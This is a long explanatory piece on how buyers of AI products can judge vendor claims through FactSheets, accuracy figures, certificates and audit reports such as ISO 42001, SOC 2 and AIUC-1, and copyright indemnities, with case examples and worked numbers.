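Vendors had good commercial reasons to treat the form as an advertisement. The registry is searchable, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its answers, and another wanted to show how its product differed from the competition. In their FactSheets, vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" and to give "always-available, tireless, and patient support". Under the item on performance, one company reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't measure whether the reports were correct.

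Some buyers wanted a sales pitch too. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works," and cared only about whether it solved the problem. Since the coalition's reviewers check mainly for completeness, a vendor can get its listing by writing a slogan instead of a test report, which takes more work.

A candid answer can also lose a vendor sales, and a vendor that expects this will leave out its performance figures. Two of the FactSheets came from vendors of chatbots for office staff. One vendor wrote that its product "demonstrates high accuracy". The other reported a precision of 79.5% and a target of 90%. The second answer is far more useful, but a hurried official could easily conclude that the first product is better.

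Several vendors said they feared what others would do with their answers, and small firms without lawyers were especially nervous. Public-records laws let anyone request documents from US government agencies, and one vendor warned that whatever it wrote "could get right into your competitor's hands". In an earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the coalition told vendors that it might publish their answers. Vendors most wanted to protect their prompts, fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a task) and internal rules of thumb.

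This fear is a better reason to withhold methods than test results, because a competitor could learn a lot from a vendor's prompts but very little from knowing that its translations scored 85%. Yet according to the Carnegie Endowment, a translation software vendor told a public agency that its accuracy metric was proprietary, even though the agency needed the figure to compare bids. A vendor may also stay silent because it never tested its product or because the results were poor, and a buyer cannot tell which reason applies.

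Other vendors could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to. A company that builds on GPT-4, for example, does not know what OpenAI trained it on. Some used the form to state the limits of their responsibility, saying that performance depended on the customer's data or on how staff wrote prompts. Pressing these vendors harder won't produce the missing information unless they can press the developer for it.

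### What "90% accuracy" leaves out

One FactSheet listed the product's performance as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Kuehnert and colleagues treat an evaluation as a combination of a dataset and a way of scoring performance on it, and this answer describes neither. If the product were a chatbot for a city's residents, the city would need to know at least which questions the vendor tested and how it scored the answers before the figure meant much.

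A buyer checking a vendor's claim that its chatbot is 90% accurate would first need to know how many test questions the vendor used. If the chatbot got nine out of ten right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. If it got 900 out of 1,000 right, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

The mix of questions can matter even more. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about opening hours but only 50% of questions about who qualifies for housing aid. If 90% of the test questions were about opening hours and the rest about housing aid, it would score 90.5%. If residents ask about the two subjects equally often, they will get correct answers 72.5% of the time.

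An accuracy score can also leave out the questions a chatbot declines to answer. A chatbot that declines 40% of questions and gets 90% of the rest right has answered only 54% of all the questions correctly, but its vendor can still report 90%. The city should also ask who decided which answers were right, whether a half-right answer counted, and which version of the model the vendor tested, since an update may have changed the results. It should also find out how well its existing search page does on the same questions.

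Finally, a single accuracy figure counts all errors equally, though some may do more harm than others. A resident who gets the wrong opening hours wastes a trip, while one who gets the wrong deadline for an appeal may lose their home.

The city could answer most of these questions itself by testing the chatbot. It could take 200 real questions from its call centre, remove personal details, and have staff who know the answers mark the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot got 90% right, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The test might take a few days of staff time, and the vendor could not have prepared for the exact questions. It would be much less effective at finding rare errors or faults that show up only months later.

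### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that buyers should treat the FactSheet as the start of a longer exchange with the vendor, which can bring out better information. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. When another says that conditions for poor performance "totally depend on the use case", the city can describe its own use and ask again.

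Some interviewees had found that this worked. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". One vendor had learned from selling to state and local governments that sharing more information brought better opportunities. A nervous vendor may well disclose more in a less threatening conversation than on a public form.

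The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the written answers are poor. The researchers scored the FactSheets themselves, but for the conversations they relied on the accounts of participants, who were recruited because they were already active in the coalition. The researchers also worked in partnership with the coalition's leaders and volunteered at its meetings, which gave them unusual access but may have made them more sympathetic to the form. The study did not follow purchases from FactSheet to contract, so it could not measure how often officials asked follow-up questions or whether the replies changed what they bought. Many small cities have nobody with the time or knowledge to ask follow-up questions.

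They still recommend that the coalition not base its quality certification on FactSheets alone, and that governments combine the forms with independent audits and product trials. They also suggest that governments tell one another how past purchases turned out. This would cost little and partly restore the check that brand names provide in other markets, because a vendor that disappointed one city would risk losing others as customers.

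Vendors may be more candid in a meeting than in writing because what they say aloud doesn't go into a public file. But a buyer will find it harder to prove later that a spoken claim was false.

### When a false answer costs the vendor something

In its case against Pieces Technologies, Texas had a written claim it could use. The company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, Fierce Healthcare reported, which is the same rate as its figure of 1 in 100,000 for severe hallucinations. At least four major hospitals had been sending patients' data to Pieces in real time so that its AI could summarise each patient's condition for staff, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*.

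A hospital could hardly have checked such a claim. If the rate refers to summaries, staff would have to read about 300,000 of them without finding a severe hallucination to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. If they read 1,000 and found none, they could rule out only rates above about 0.3%, 300 times the rate Pieces advertised. A state investigator can go further by examining how the company arrived at its number.

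Pieces paid nothing but agreed to disclose clearly in its future advertising how it defines its metrics, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. The settlement requires one company to give its customers some of the detail that most vendors leave off their FactSheets.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business claims nationally, has since brought cases of its own. In November 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons. The settlement let some of the schools that had bought scanners cancel their contracts. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado agreed to stop making claims it could not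 support, but paid no fine. DoNotPay, which had marketed a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000.

The sums are small partly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks an existing order. The option to cancel contracts may have hurt Evolv more than a modest fine would have, because it took away some of the revenue that the disputed claims had helped to win.

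Whether such cases deter other vendors depends on how likely those vendors think they are to be caught. Suppose a false accuracy figure wins a vendor one contract worth $500,000, and regulators catch one such claim in fifty. If getting caught costs $200,000 in legal fees, the expected cost of lying is $4,000. If it also drives away ten customers worth $500,000 each, the expected cost rises to $104,000, and lying is still profitable. At those odds, getting caught would have to cost more than $25 million to make lying unprofitable. The one-in-fifty rate is a guess, but even with ten customers lost, the rate would have to be nearly one in ten to deter the vendor. A rate that high is unlikely, given that there have been only a handful of cases in a market where hundreds of vendors sell to local governments alone.

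Large companies may be more careful than this sum suggests, because they have more customers to lose and lawyers who read their advertising. But the safest course is often to delete the number, which leaves a regulator with nothing to dispute. Unless vendors must disclose results, penalties for false figures therefore encourage both honest and dishonest vendors to be vague. Buyers can counter this by refusing to buy without a figure, as one city's IT director did when a vendor called its results proprietary.

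## Certificates and audit reports

A buyer who doubts a vendor's own answers can ask what an outside auditor found. The table compares four schemes that AI vendors use, and the vendor pays in all of them.

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who examines it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | The company's policies and processes for managing AI | An accredited certification company | A full audit, then usually yearly checks |
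| SOC 2 | Controls that protect customers' data | A licensed public accountant | Yearly |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Depends on the audit behind the listing, such as one for ISO 42001 | The firm that did that audit | As for that audit |
| AIUC-1 | How an AI agent behaves under attack, and the vendor's practices | The standard's publisher tests the agent, and a separate firm audits the vendor | Yearly audit, quarterly tests |

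*ISO 42001 explained*, a guide by the certifier DQS, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. The auditor typically reads the company's documents first and then checks whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between.

ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, security or risk, and from doing those clients' internal audits, even under another name. A company that wants to put a conformity mark on an AI product needs a separate scheme for products, so a vendor that calls its chatbot "ISO 42001 certified" is claiming more than the certificate covers.

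A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, objects to calling it a certification. The accountant gives the same level of assurance as in an audit of financial statements. The report may cover any of five subjects (security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity), so two vendors that both "have SOC 2" may have had very different examinations. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers how well they worked over some months. Type II reports list the auditor's tests and any failures, which makes them more useful to a careful buyer than a certificate.

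A listing in STAR, the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, often involves no new examination. *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has one entry, for ISO 42001, so a buyer who counts Anthropic's certificate and its listing as separate evidence is counting one audit twice. OpenAI's listing in mid-2025 held the company's own answers to a questionnaire, so two developers in the same registry may have had very different amounts of outside checking.

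### What two large developers' certificates cover

Anthropic lists ISO 42001, ISO 27001 (an older standard for managing information security) and both types of SOC 2 report for its commercial products, which include Claude for Work and the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. It describes its consumer products separately. Neither this list nor the registry entry gives the scope of the ISO 42001 certificate. A buyer would have to request the certificate to learn whether it covers training and releasing new models or only running existing products.

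Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was more specific, announcing in November 2024 that its ISO 42001 certificate covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A year later it passed its first surveillance audit, in which the auditor reported no departures from the standard. Customers use Bedrock to run models from several developers, including Anthropic. The certificate concerns how AWS manages Bedrock and is no evidence of how carefully the other developers trained or tested their models.

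Suppose the hospital's note-taking assistant comes from a small vendor and runs on Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. The hospital could collect ISO 42001 certificates from the vendor, AWS and Anthropic without receiving any test results for the assistant.

### How a certified company can release a dangerous model

If a developer with an ISO 42001 certificate finds that its new model gives novices real help in making a pathogen, it can still release the model and keep the certificate, because the standard leaves the most important decisions to the company.

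A certificate may cover only part of a company. ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, lets a company set the boundaries of its own management system, and the requirements apply only within them. A developer could certify the division that sells to businesses and leave out the staff who train models. A buyer could spot this by reading the certificate's scope.

If the developer includes model training, it must assess the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and societies and document every risk it identifies, so it cannot leave the pathogen out of its records. But it also writes the criteria for which risks are acceptable. Management might accept this risk if the model refuses at least 95% of dangerous requests. If the model refuses 96% in testing, staff record the result and management approves the release. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success,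 someone who tries 50 phrasings of a request has an 87% chance of getting an answer.

The auditor checks whether the company has set criteria, applied them and kept records, and the company did all three. The standard has no maximum level of danger for the auditor to enforce. A company may also leave out safeguards the standard lists if it justifies the omission. According to a note to the definition of "control", controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

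The auditor does have some power. The company's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and an illegal release would break that commitment. If the company's safety framework committed it to withholding such a model, and the framework was part of the certified system, the auditor should record a violation. The company would then have to correct the problem, but it might do so by weakening the framework.

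This results from the standard's breadth more than from a drafting mistake. ISO wrote it for organisations of any size that make or use AI, and a limit suited to pathogen risks would be irrelevant to a city buying software to detect potholes. Assessing risks systematically may also help a company notice some it would have missed. But a buyer who treats the certificate as an assessment of the model will be misled.

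### A certificate that rests on tests

AIUC-1 comes closer to a judgment on a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, publishes the standard, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and societal risks. According to Schellman, an audit firm, AIUC's staff help the vendor fix gaps and then attack the vendor's agent to see whether it makes things up, leaks data, uses tools unsafely or produces harmful output. Schellman then audits the evidence against the standard. The standards company BSI also sells the certification. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the process as adversarial testing combined with a structured audit.

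AIUC-1 requires quarterly retests because products change between audits, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest retest as well.

If someone tested the imaginary developer's model in this way, management's 95% criterion would no longer decide the outcome. If the test included the relevant requests, the tester would get dangerous answers to about 4% of them, and if the pass mark were strict enough, the developer would have to repair the model or fail. Someone still has to choose the attacks and decide how many failures to allow. The summary in Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast in which AIUC and Schellman discuss the scheme, leaves this out when it claims that nobody can commoditize the scheme because an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or doesn't. Even a perfect result on thousands of attacks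 is weak evidence about other kinds of attack, which real attackers will look for.

An agent's result also may not apply to the underlying model. A customer-service agent might pass because its vendor added a filter that blocks every question about biology, but anyone who can use the same model without the filter can still ask those questions.

AIUC has its own conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, helps vendors prepare and runs the tests, whereas ISO's rules keep certifiers from advising their clients. A separate firm does the final audit, which helps, but it relies partly on AIUC's test results. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post from an AI security vendor, lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among AIUC's investors, which might matter to a buyer when AIUC tests an agent built on Claude. However, AIUC ties certification to insurance, which should make lenient testing expensive.

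### Who chooses the auditor

Barring auditors from consulting doesn't remove a more basic conflict of interest, because the vendor picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. An auditor may lose the client if it reports too many problems, while underreporting endangers its reputation and, in the case of SOC 2, its licence only if someone finds out.

Middlemen have made this conflict worse for SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software companies that help vendors gather evidence for their audits. The software can save time, but some of these companies promise results within weeks or even hours, and some refer their customers to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Suppose an accounting firm charges $15,000 per report and gets 200 clients a year from one software company. If a harsh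 report led the software company to stop referring clients, the firm would lose $3 million a year, far more than the $15,000 from the one client.

Terry O'Brien of Schellman told the journal that some high-volume firms issue reports that are identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, so O'Brien has an interest in making the complaint. The software companies argue they make SOC 2 cheaper to obtain and more efficient.

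In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client made much more serious accusations against one such company, Delve. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleged that the start-up faked evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors who approved them without doing the work. Delve denies this, and The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed similarities between reports to standard industry templates, and that several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, said they were moving to rivals. Neither outlet confirmed the accusations, and clients may leave an accused company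 whether or not it is guilty.

The AICPA has responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. US accounting firms that do this kind of work undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of it. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, inspecting one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may now compare about five files from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across those files, the work doesn't meet professional standards.

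This is a sensible way to tell a harmless template from an empty audit. Honest reports on a ten-person start-up and a national payroll company may share headings and stock phrases, but they should not describe the same risks. The AICPA has also warned accountants, in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements*, about contracts that let a software company control an audit's scope, timing or evidence. Pawlicki says most SOC reports come from credible firms that do the work properly. That may well be true, but Pawlicki gives no figure, and the AICPA represents the accountants who write the reports.

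### What happened when researchers changed who paid

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

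Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Their more honest auditing also led the plants to cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the main comparison can't show how much each contributed. Auditors have less reason to lie if they no longer depend on the plant for work, but also if they expect an engineer to repeat their measurements, whoever pays them. Copying only the random assignment might have a smaller effect.

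The reform would also work fairly well for SOC 2. Suppose an accountant samples 25 former employees of a company and reports that the company closed all their accounts on time. A second accountant could sample another 25, and if 8 of their accounts were still open, the first report would look very doubtful. Testers could similarly repeat some of AIUC's attacks on an agent.

Having a regulator assign auditors at random and pay them from a pool would do much less for ISO 42001. Auditors in Gujarat had a measurement they could falsify and a legal limit to compare it with. In the pathogen example, the auditor has no reason to lie. An auditor assigned and paid this way would truthfully report that the developer had followed its own criteria, and the model would be just as dangerous.

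Gujarat's plants also had to accept the auditors they were given, whereas an AI vendor can usually refuse and sell to someone else. A large group of buyers might be able to insist on choosing the auditors. For example, the GovAI Coalition's 850 or so agencies could ask vendors to pay into a fund and let the coalition pick the auditors. The coalition would need enough competent auditors, and it is easier to find people who can check password policies than people who can test whether a model can help make a weapon.

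Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were less trustworthy than others, which suggests that the same conflict can affect which companies apply. Dubious sites may have had the most to gain from a seal that was easy to get. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised on sites it had approved, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

AI vendors are in a different position, because many need a SOC 2 report to fulfil their contracts with customers. If careful and careless vendors alike must have one, buyers may learn little from it, but it shouldn't attract careless vendors in particular. The market for AIUC-1 looks more like TRUSTe's, since few buyers require the certificate yet and a vendor with a doubtful reputation might want it most. Unless the tests are strict enough to keep such vendors out, AIUC-1 would repeat TRUSTe's problem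 of attracting them.

Researchers could adapt Edelman's method by comparing how often certified and uncertified AI vendors suffer data breaches. They would need to compare vendors of similar size, because large companies hold more certificates and attract more attacks.

### What certificates do well

A vendor preparing for its first audit has to find out who can read customers' data, revoke access from those who shouldn't have it and decide how it would respond to a breach, which many start-ups would otherwise put off. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security treat an auditor's findings as a chance to improve their controls. Even a vendor that cares only about the sale may improve its security, as long as the auditor actually checks its controls.

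Sharing one audit among many buyers also saves a lot of work. If 500 customers each spent $10,000 inspecting the same vendor, they would spend $5 million in total. A single thorough audit for $100,000 could answer most of their security questions. This matters most to small buyers such as a rural clinic, which may have nobody able to inspect a cloud service and would otherwise have to rely on the vendor's word.

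Even the clinic should check that the report covers the product it is buying, that the dates are recent and that the tests fit the vendor's business. Journal of Accountancy also recommends looking into the accounting firm's size, experience and peer review results, and being wary of reports in which the auditor mostly took the client's word. The clinic should read the list of failed tests especially closely. A report with no failures could come from an excellent vendor or from an auditor who never checked, but one that describes two failures and how the vendor fixed them is some evidence that the auditor looked.

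## Copyright indemnities

A vendor can also back its product with a financial guarantee, so the buyer doesn't have to find and trust an auditor. The guarantee AI vendors offer most readily is the copyright indemnity, which covers customers sued for copyright infringement over the AI's output.

Customers want indemnities because they can infringe copyright without knowing it. Models memorise some of their training data and can closely reproduce certain passages or pictures, and a user who has never seen the original won't recognise the copy. Ignorance is generally no defence in US copyright law, although it can lower the damages. A court can award up to $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

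### How vendors came to take on the risk

In early 2023, customers usually had to indemnify AI vendors. OpenAI's March 2023 terms required users to defend the company against claims arising from their use of its services, including claims over text its models generated for them. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, warned that it would collect from users who knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost it money. Microsoft's current standard licence still requires customers to defend Microsoft against some intellectual property claims, but its copyright commitment suspends that duty for the AI outputs the commitment covers.

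In June 2023, Adobe offered to indemnify businesses on certain plans for pictures made with Firefly, its image model. Microsoft and IBM followed in September, Google in October, and OpenAI and Amazon in November. Anthropic did the same at the end of the year, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Its new terms took effect on 1 January 2024 for companies using its models through its own interface, and shortly afterwards for those using them through Amazon's Bedrock.

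Smith and Nowbar (2023), in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, gave three reasons for Microsoft's promise. The first was that customers were paying for the product, so legal trouble from using it should be Microsoft's problem, as it had been with patent claims for about two decades. The second was that Microsoft, rather than its customers, should answer authors' concerns. The third was that Microsoft had built filters to make infringing output less likely, and the promise would give customers a reason to leave them on.

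Vendors introduced these indemnities because customers were worried about lawsuits. The worry has lasted, and about half of the organisations surveyed by McKinsey and the AI Index still called intellectual property a relevant risk. Competition probably explains why the indemnities spread so quickly, since once Microsoft offered one, salespeople at rivals that didn't would have had to explain why to customers.

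### How the promise works

Copyright indemnities cover only paying customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover "paid use" of its services. Google's clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, excludes free use and use paid for with credits. OpenAI's *Service terms* provide an output indemnity to customers of its API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. The clause doesn't mention ChatGPT Business, the plan a small firm is more likely to buy. OpenAI doesn't indemnify customers for preview features, and neither does Google, according to Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*.

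The indemnity also tends to cover only the company that signed the contract. If a small vendor builds the hospital's note-taking assistant on Claude, Anthropic's customer is the vendor, so the hospital would need a separate indemnity from the vendor, which may have too little money to honour it. Buying Claude through Bedrock doesn't add an indemnity from Amazon, because AWS treats other developers' models there as "Third-Party Content" and indemnifies customers only for its own models and services.

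A rights holder could complain that an output copies a work, or that the developer copied works without permission to train the model. Google Cloud offers an indemnity for each, and Anthropic covers both in one clause. Amazon's clause for generative AI covers only outputs.

An indemnity against claims over training data probably costs a developer little. The customer took no part in the training, so the rights holder would normally sue the developer, which would have to defend itself anyway. A court order against the model is a greater risk to the customer. If OpenAI expects an infringement claim against a service, it promises to obtain a licence, or to replace or modify the service. If neither is practicable, it can end the contract and refund unused prepayments. That clause would not cover a customer's cost of rebuilding a product it had built on the model.

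A customer that receives a claim must tell the vendor promptly and let the vendor run the defence. Anthropic can refuse to pay because of late notice only if the delay materially harms the defence, whereas AWS covers a claim only if the customer gives prompt notice. AWS also requires the customer to have kept enough records to show that it qualifies for cover.

The vendor then chooses the lawyers and the strategy, since it is paying, but its interests may differ from the customer's. A marketing firm might want to settle quickly, while the vendor might want to fight for a precedent that protects it in other cases. Customers have some say over settlements. AWS needs their written consent, which they can't unreasonably withhold. Anthropic's customers can reject a settlement that makes them admit wrongdoing or imposes a continuing duty on them. OpenAI can settle without asking the customer if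 the settlement doesn't make the customer accept liability, admit anything or lose rights.

The vendor pays for the defence against a copyright claim and for any judgment or approved settlement. It doesn't pay for the customer's other losses, such as pulped posters or a lost client, and the indemnity is the customer's only remedy under the contract for such a claim.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS put no cap on these payments, which is unusual. For most other failures, OpenAI and Anthropic limit what they owe to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that spends $12,000 a year on an AI service could therefore recover at most $12,000 if an ordinary breach of contract cost it $300,000. If it lost the same amount in a copyright case that the indemnity covers, it could recover the full $300,000.

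### Where the terms differ

The table compares the current promises of five vendors.

| Vendor | Date of terms | What has cover | Safeguards the customer must use | Other notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Revised August 2026 | Output of paid Copilots and of OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service | Built-in safety systems, plus a published list of safeguards where the customer can configure them | The customer must have rights to its inputs, including data used to customise a model |
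| Google Cloud | List of services from April 2026 | Output of released versions of Gemini, Imagen and Veo, and of other listed services | Google's tools for responsible use | No cover for use after a rights holder complains |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Output of the programming interface and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Any relevant citation, filtering or safety features | No cover for output that the customer modified or combined with another company's products |
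| Anthropic | June 2025 | Paid use of its commercial services, their output and their training data | None listed separately, but the customer must not breach the terms | No cover to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's changes or combinations |
| AWS | May 2026, with services added in August | Output of Amazon's own models and listed services | Available filters and instructions | No cover for use after notice to stop, or for infringement caused by the customer's fine-tuning |

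Adobe's promise is narrower in a different way, because it depends on the plan a business buys and on which Firefly features it uses.

All five vendors in the table exclude trademark claims over output used in trade. A company that generates a logo resembling somebody else's would have no cover, as TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* points out. Microsoft says in its FAQ that its commitment includes trademarks, patents and trade secrets, but a buyer should rely on the contract, which is less generous.

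The vendors also exclude knowing infringement, but they define it differently. Anthropic withholds cover if the customer should know that its use infringes someone's rights, Microsoft if the customer should know that infringement is likely, and AWS if the customer should know that the output "may infringe". Almost any picture of a cartoon animal may infringe someone's rights, so a strict reading of AWS's wording would leave very little cover.

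The rules on modified output matter even more, since most people change a model's output before publishing it. Anthropic's exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the customer's modification. If a customer shortens a paragraph that already copied someone else's work, the shortening didn't cause the problem and Anthropic should still pay. OpenAI's exclusion applies wherever the customer modified the output or used it with another company's product. Read literally, that clause could remove cover from a customer who crops a picture or places it in a Microsoft Word document. An arbitrator might well read the clause less harshly, but a customer can't count on that.

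Microsoft has the most detailed rules about safeguards. A customer that builds its own application on OpenAI's models through Azure must include a metaprompt (a standing instruction) telling the model to avoid infringing copyright. It must also test the application for copied material and keep a report. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires applications that write text to block passages that match protected material. Applications that write code can flag the match instead, if the customer then complies with the licence for the matching code. Applications that generate images need the metaprompt and the tests but no additional filter. A customer that makes a claim must prove that it met these requirements.

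Customers have to keep up with changes to these rules. In August 2026 Microsoft revised its copyright commitment so that one condition covers every product with configurable safety systems. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, notes that the condition applies even to customers who keep the default settings. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* calls this a minor update to its language on "responsible use" and doesn't mention copyright, so a customer that read only the summary would have missed the change. Microsoft usually gives customers six months to adopt a new safeguard, but it can require one for a new feature immediately.

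Michael Cherry, an analyst, told Directions on Microsoft (2023) that the ban on inputs a customer has no right to use might work as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for the company, since people often don't know what they have the right to use. That criticism seems fair. The technical safeguards are easier to defend, because a customer can check whether a filter is on.

### One claim, from the poster to the settlement

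Suppose a marketing firm with 20 employees makes a poster for a drinks company. An employee asks an image generator for "a cheerful cartoon fox drinking lemonade" and gets a fox in a red scarf. The firm publishes the poster, and a film studio sues because the fox closely resembles a character from one of its children's series.

In the best case, the firm is on a plan that includes the indemnity, left every filter on, uploaded nothing and used the picture unedited. Nobody at the firm had heard of the series. The firm forwards the studio's letter the same day and takes the poster down. The vendor spends $200,000 on lawyers and settles for $60,000. The firm pays $15,000 to replace the posters and apologises to its client.

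Small changes to the story could leave the firm to pay the whole cost of the claim. If it had used ChatGPT Business, free credits from Google or a preview version of an image model, it would have had no cover for the output. If the employee had uploaded a still from the series as a guide, the claim would arise from an input the firm had no right to use. A prompt that named the character would be strong evidence that the firm knew the output was likely to infringe.

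So would an email in which a colleague asked whether the fox looked familiar. The firm couldn't protect itself by telling staff not to look, because the exclusions also apply to customers who should have known. This makes the cover weakest for the best-known characters, since a marketing firm will struggle to argue that it didn't recognise Mickey Mouse. A model is also more likely to reproduce a character that appears thousands of times in its training data, and the character's owner probably has lawyers looking for copies. The cover is much better for a drawing by an obscure illustrator, who is also much less likely to sue.

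Suppose a designer at the firm then made the scarf blue and added a slogan, which almost every advertisement needs. Neither change made the fox look more like the studio's character. The firm should keep its indemnity under Anthropic's wording for outputs, but could lose it under OpenAI's.

The studio could add a trademark claim if it sells toys and lunchboxes with the fox on them. The vendor would defend only the copyright claim, so the firm might have to hire its own lawyers for the trademark claim. If the firm left the poster up while it considered the studio's letter, AWS and Google could refuse to cover the later use.

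The drinks company is in a worse position because it also published the poster but has no contract with the AI vendor. It would probably ask the marketing firm to pay, and many clients insist on a contract that requires this. It is unclear whether the AI vendor would then reimburse the firm, because the drinks company would be suing for breach of contract, not copyright infringement.

A firm that loses its indemnity may even owe the vendor money. OpenAI's agreement still requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to "Customer Content", which OpenAI (2023) defined to include outputs. If the studio sued both companies and one of the exclusions applied, OpenAI could try to make the 20-person firm pay OpenAI's legal bill.

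### What the courts have decided

Courts have mostly ruled on developers' conduct, which affects the price of these indemnities only indirectly. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that Anthropic could train on the books but had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books, but he warned that such training would often be illegal.

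Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). None of that money went toward defending a customer. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and Judge Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent this.

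In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a competing search tool on summaries of court cases from the legal database Westlaw. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle the question for chatbots. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

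Copyright indemnities would still have value even if developers won every lawsuit over training. A court could rule that a developer was allowed to train on a studio's films and still find that a customer's AI-generated poster illegally copied the studio's fox character. The cost of defending customers depends more on how often models reproduce protected works, and who is liable when they do, than on whether the training was legal.

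In November 2025, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine songs. Its models had memorised the lyrics, and ChatGPT reproduced them in reply to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to write, but the court held OpenAI responsible. A user in Germany may therefore have little need of an indemnity if they only read the lyrics, but they still need one if they go on to use them, for example by printing them on a T-shirt.

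The High Court in London took a different view of models in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in November 2025. It held that an image model is not an "infringing copy" if it doesn't store the pictures it was trained on. Getty had dropped its copyright claim over outputs during the trial, after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. Getty won a small part of its trademark claim, because some outputs carried versions of its watermark. If a customer had published one of those pictures and Getty had sued over the watermark, the customer would have had to defend itself because of the exclusion for trademarks.

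### What the promise costs vendors

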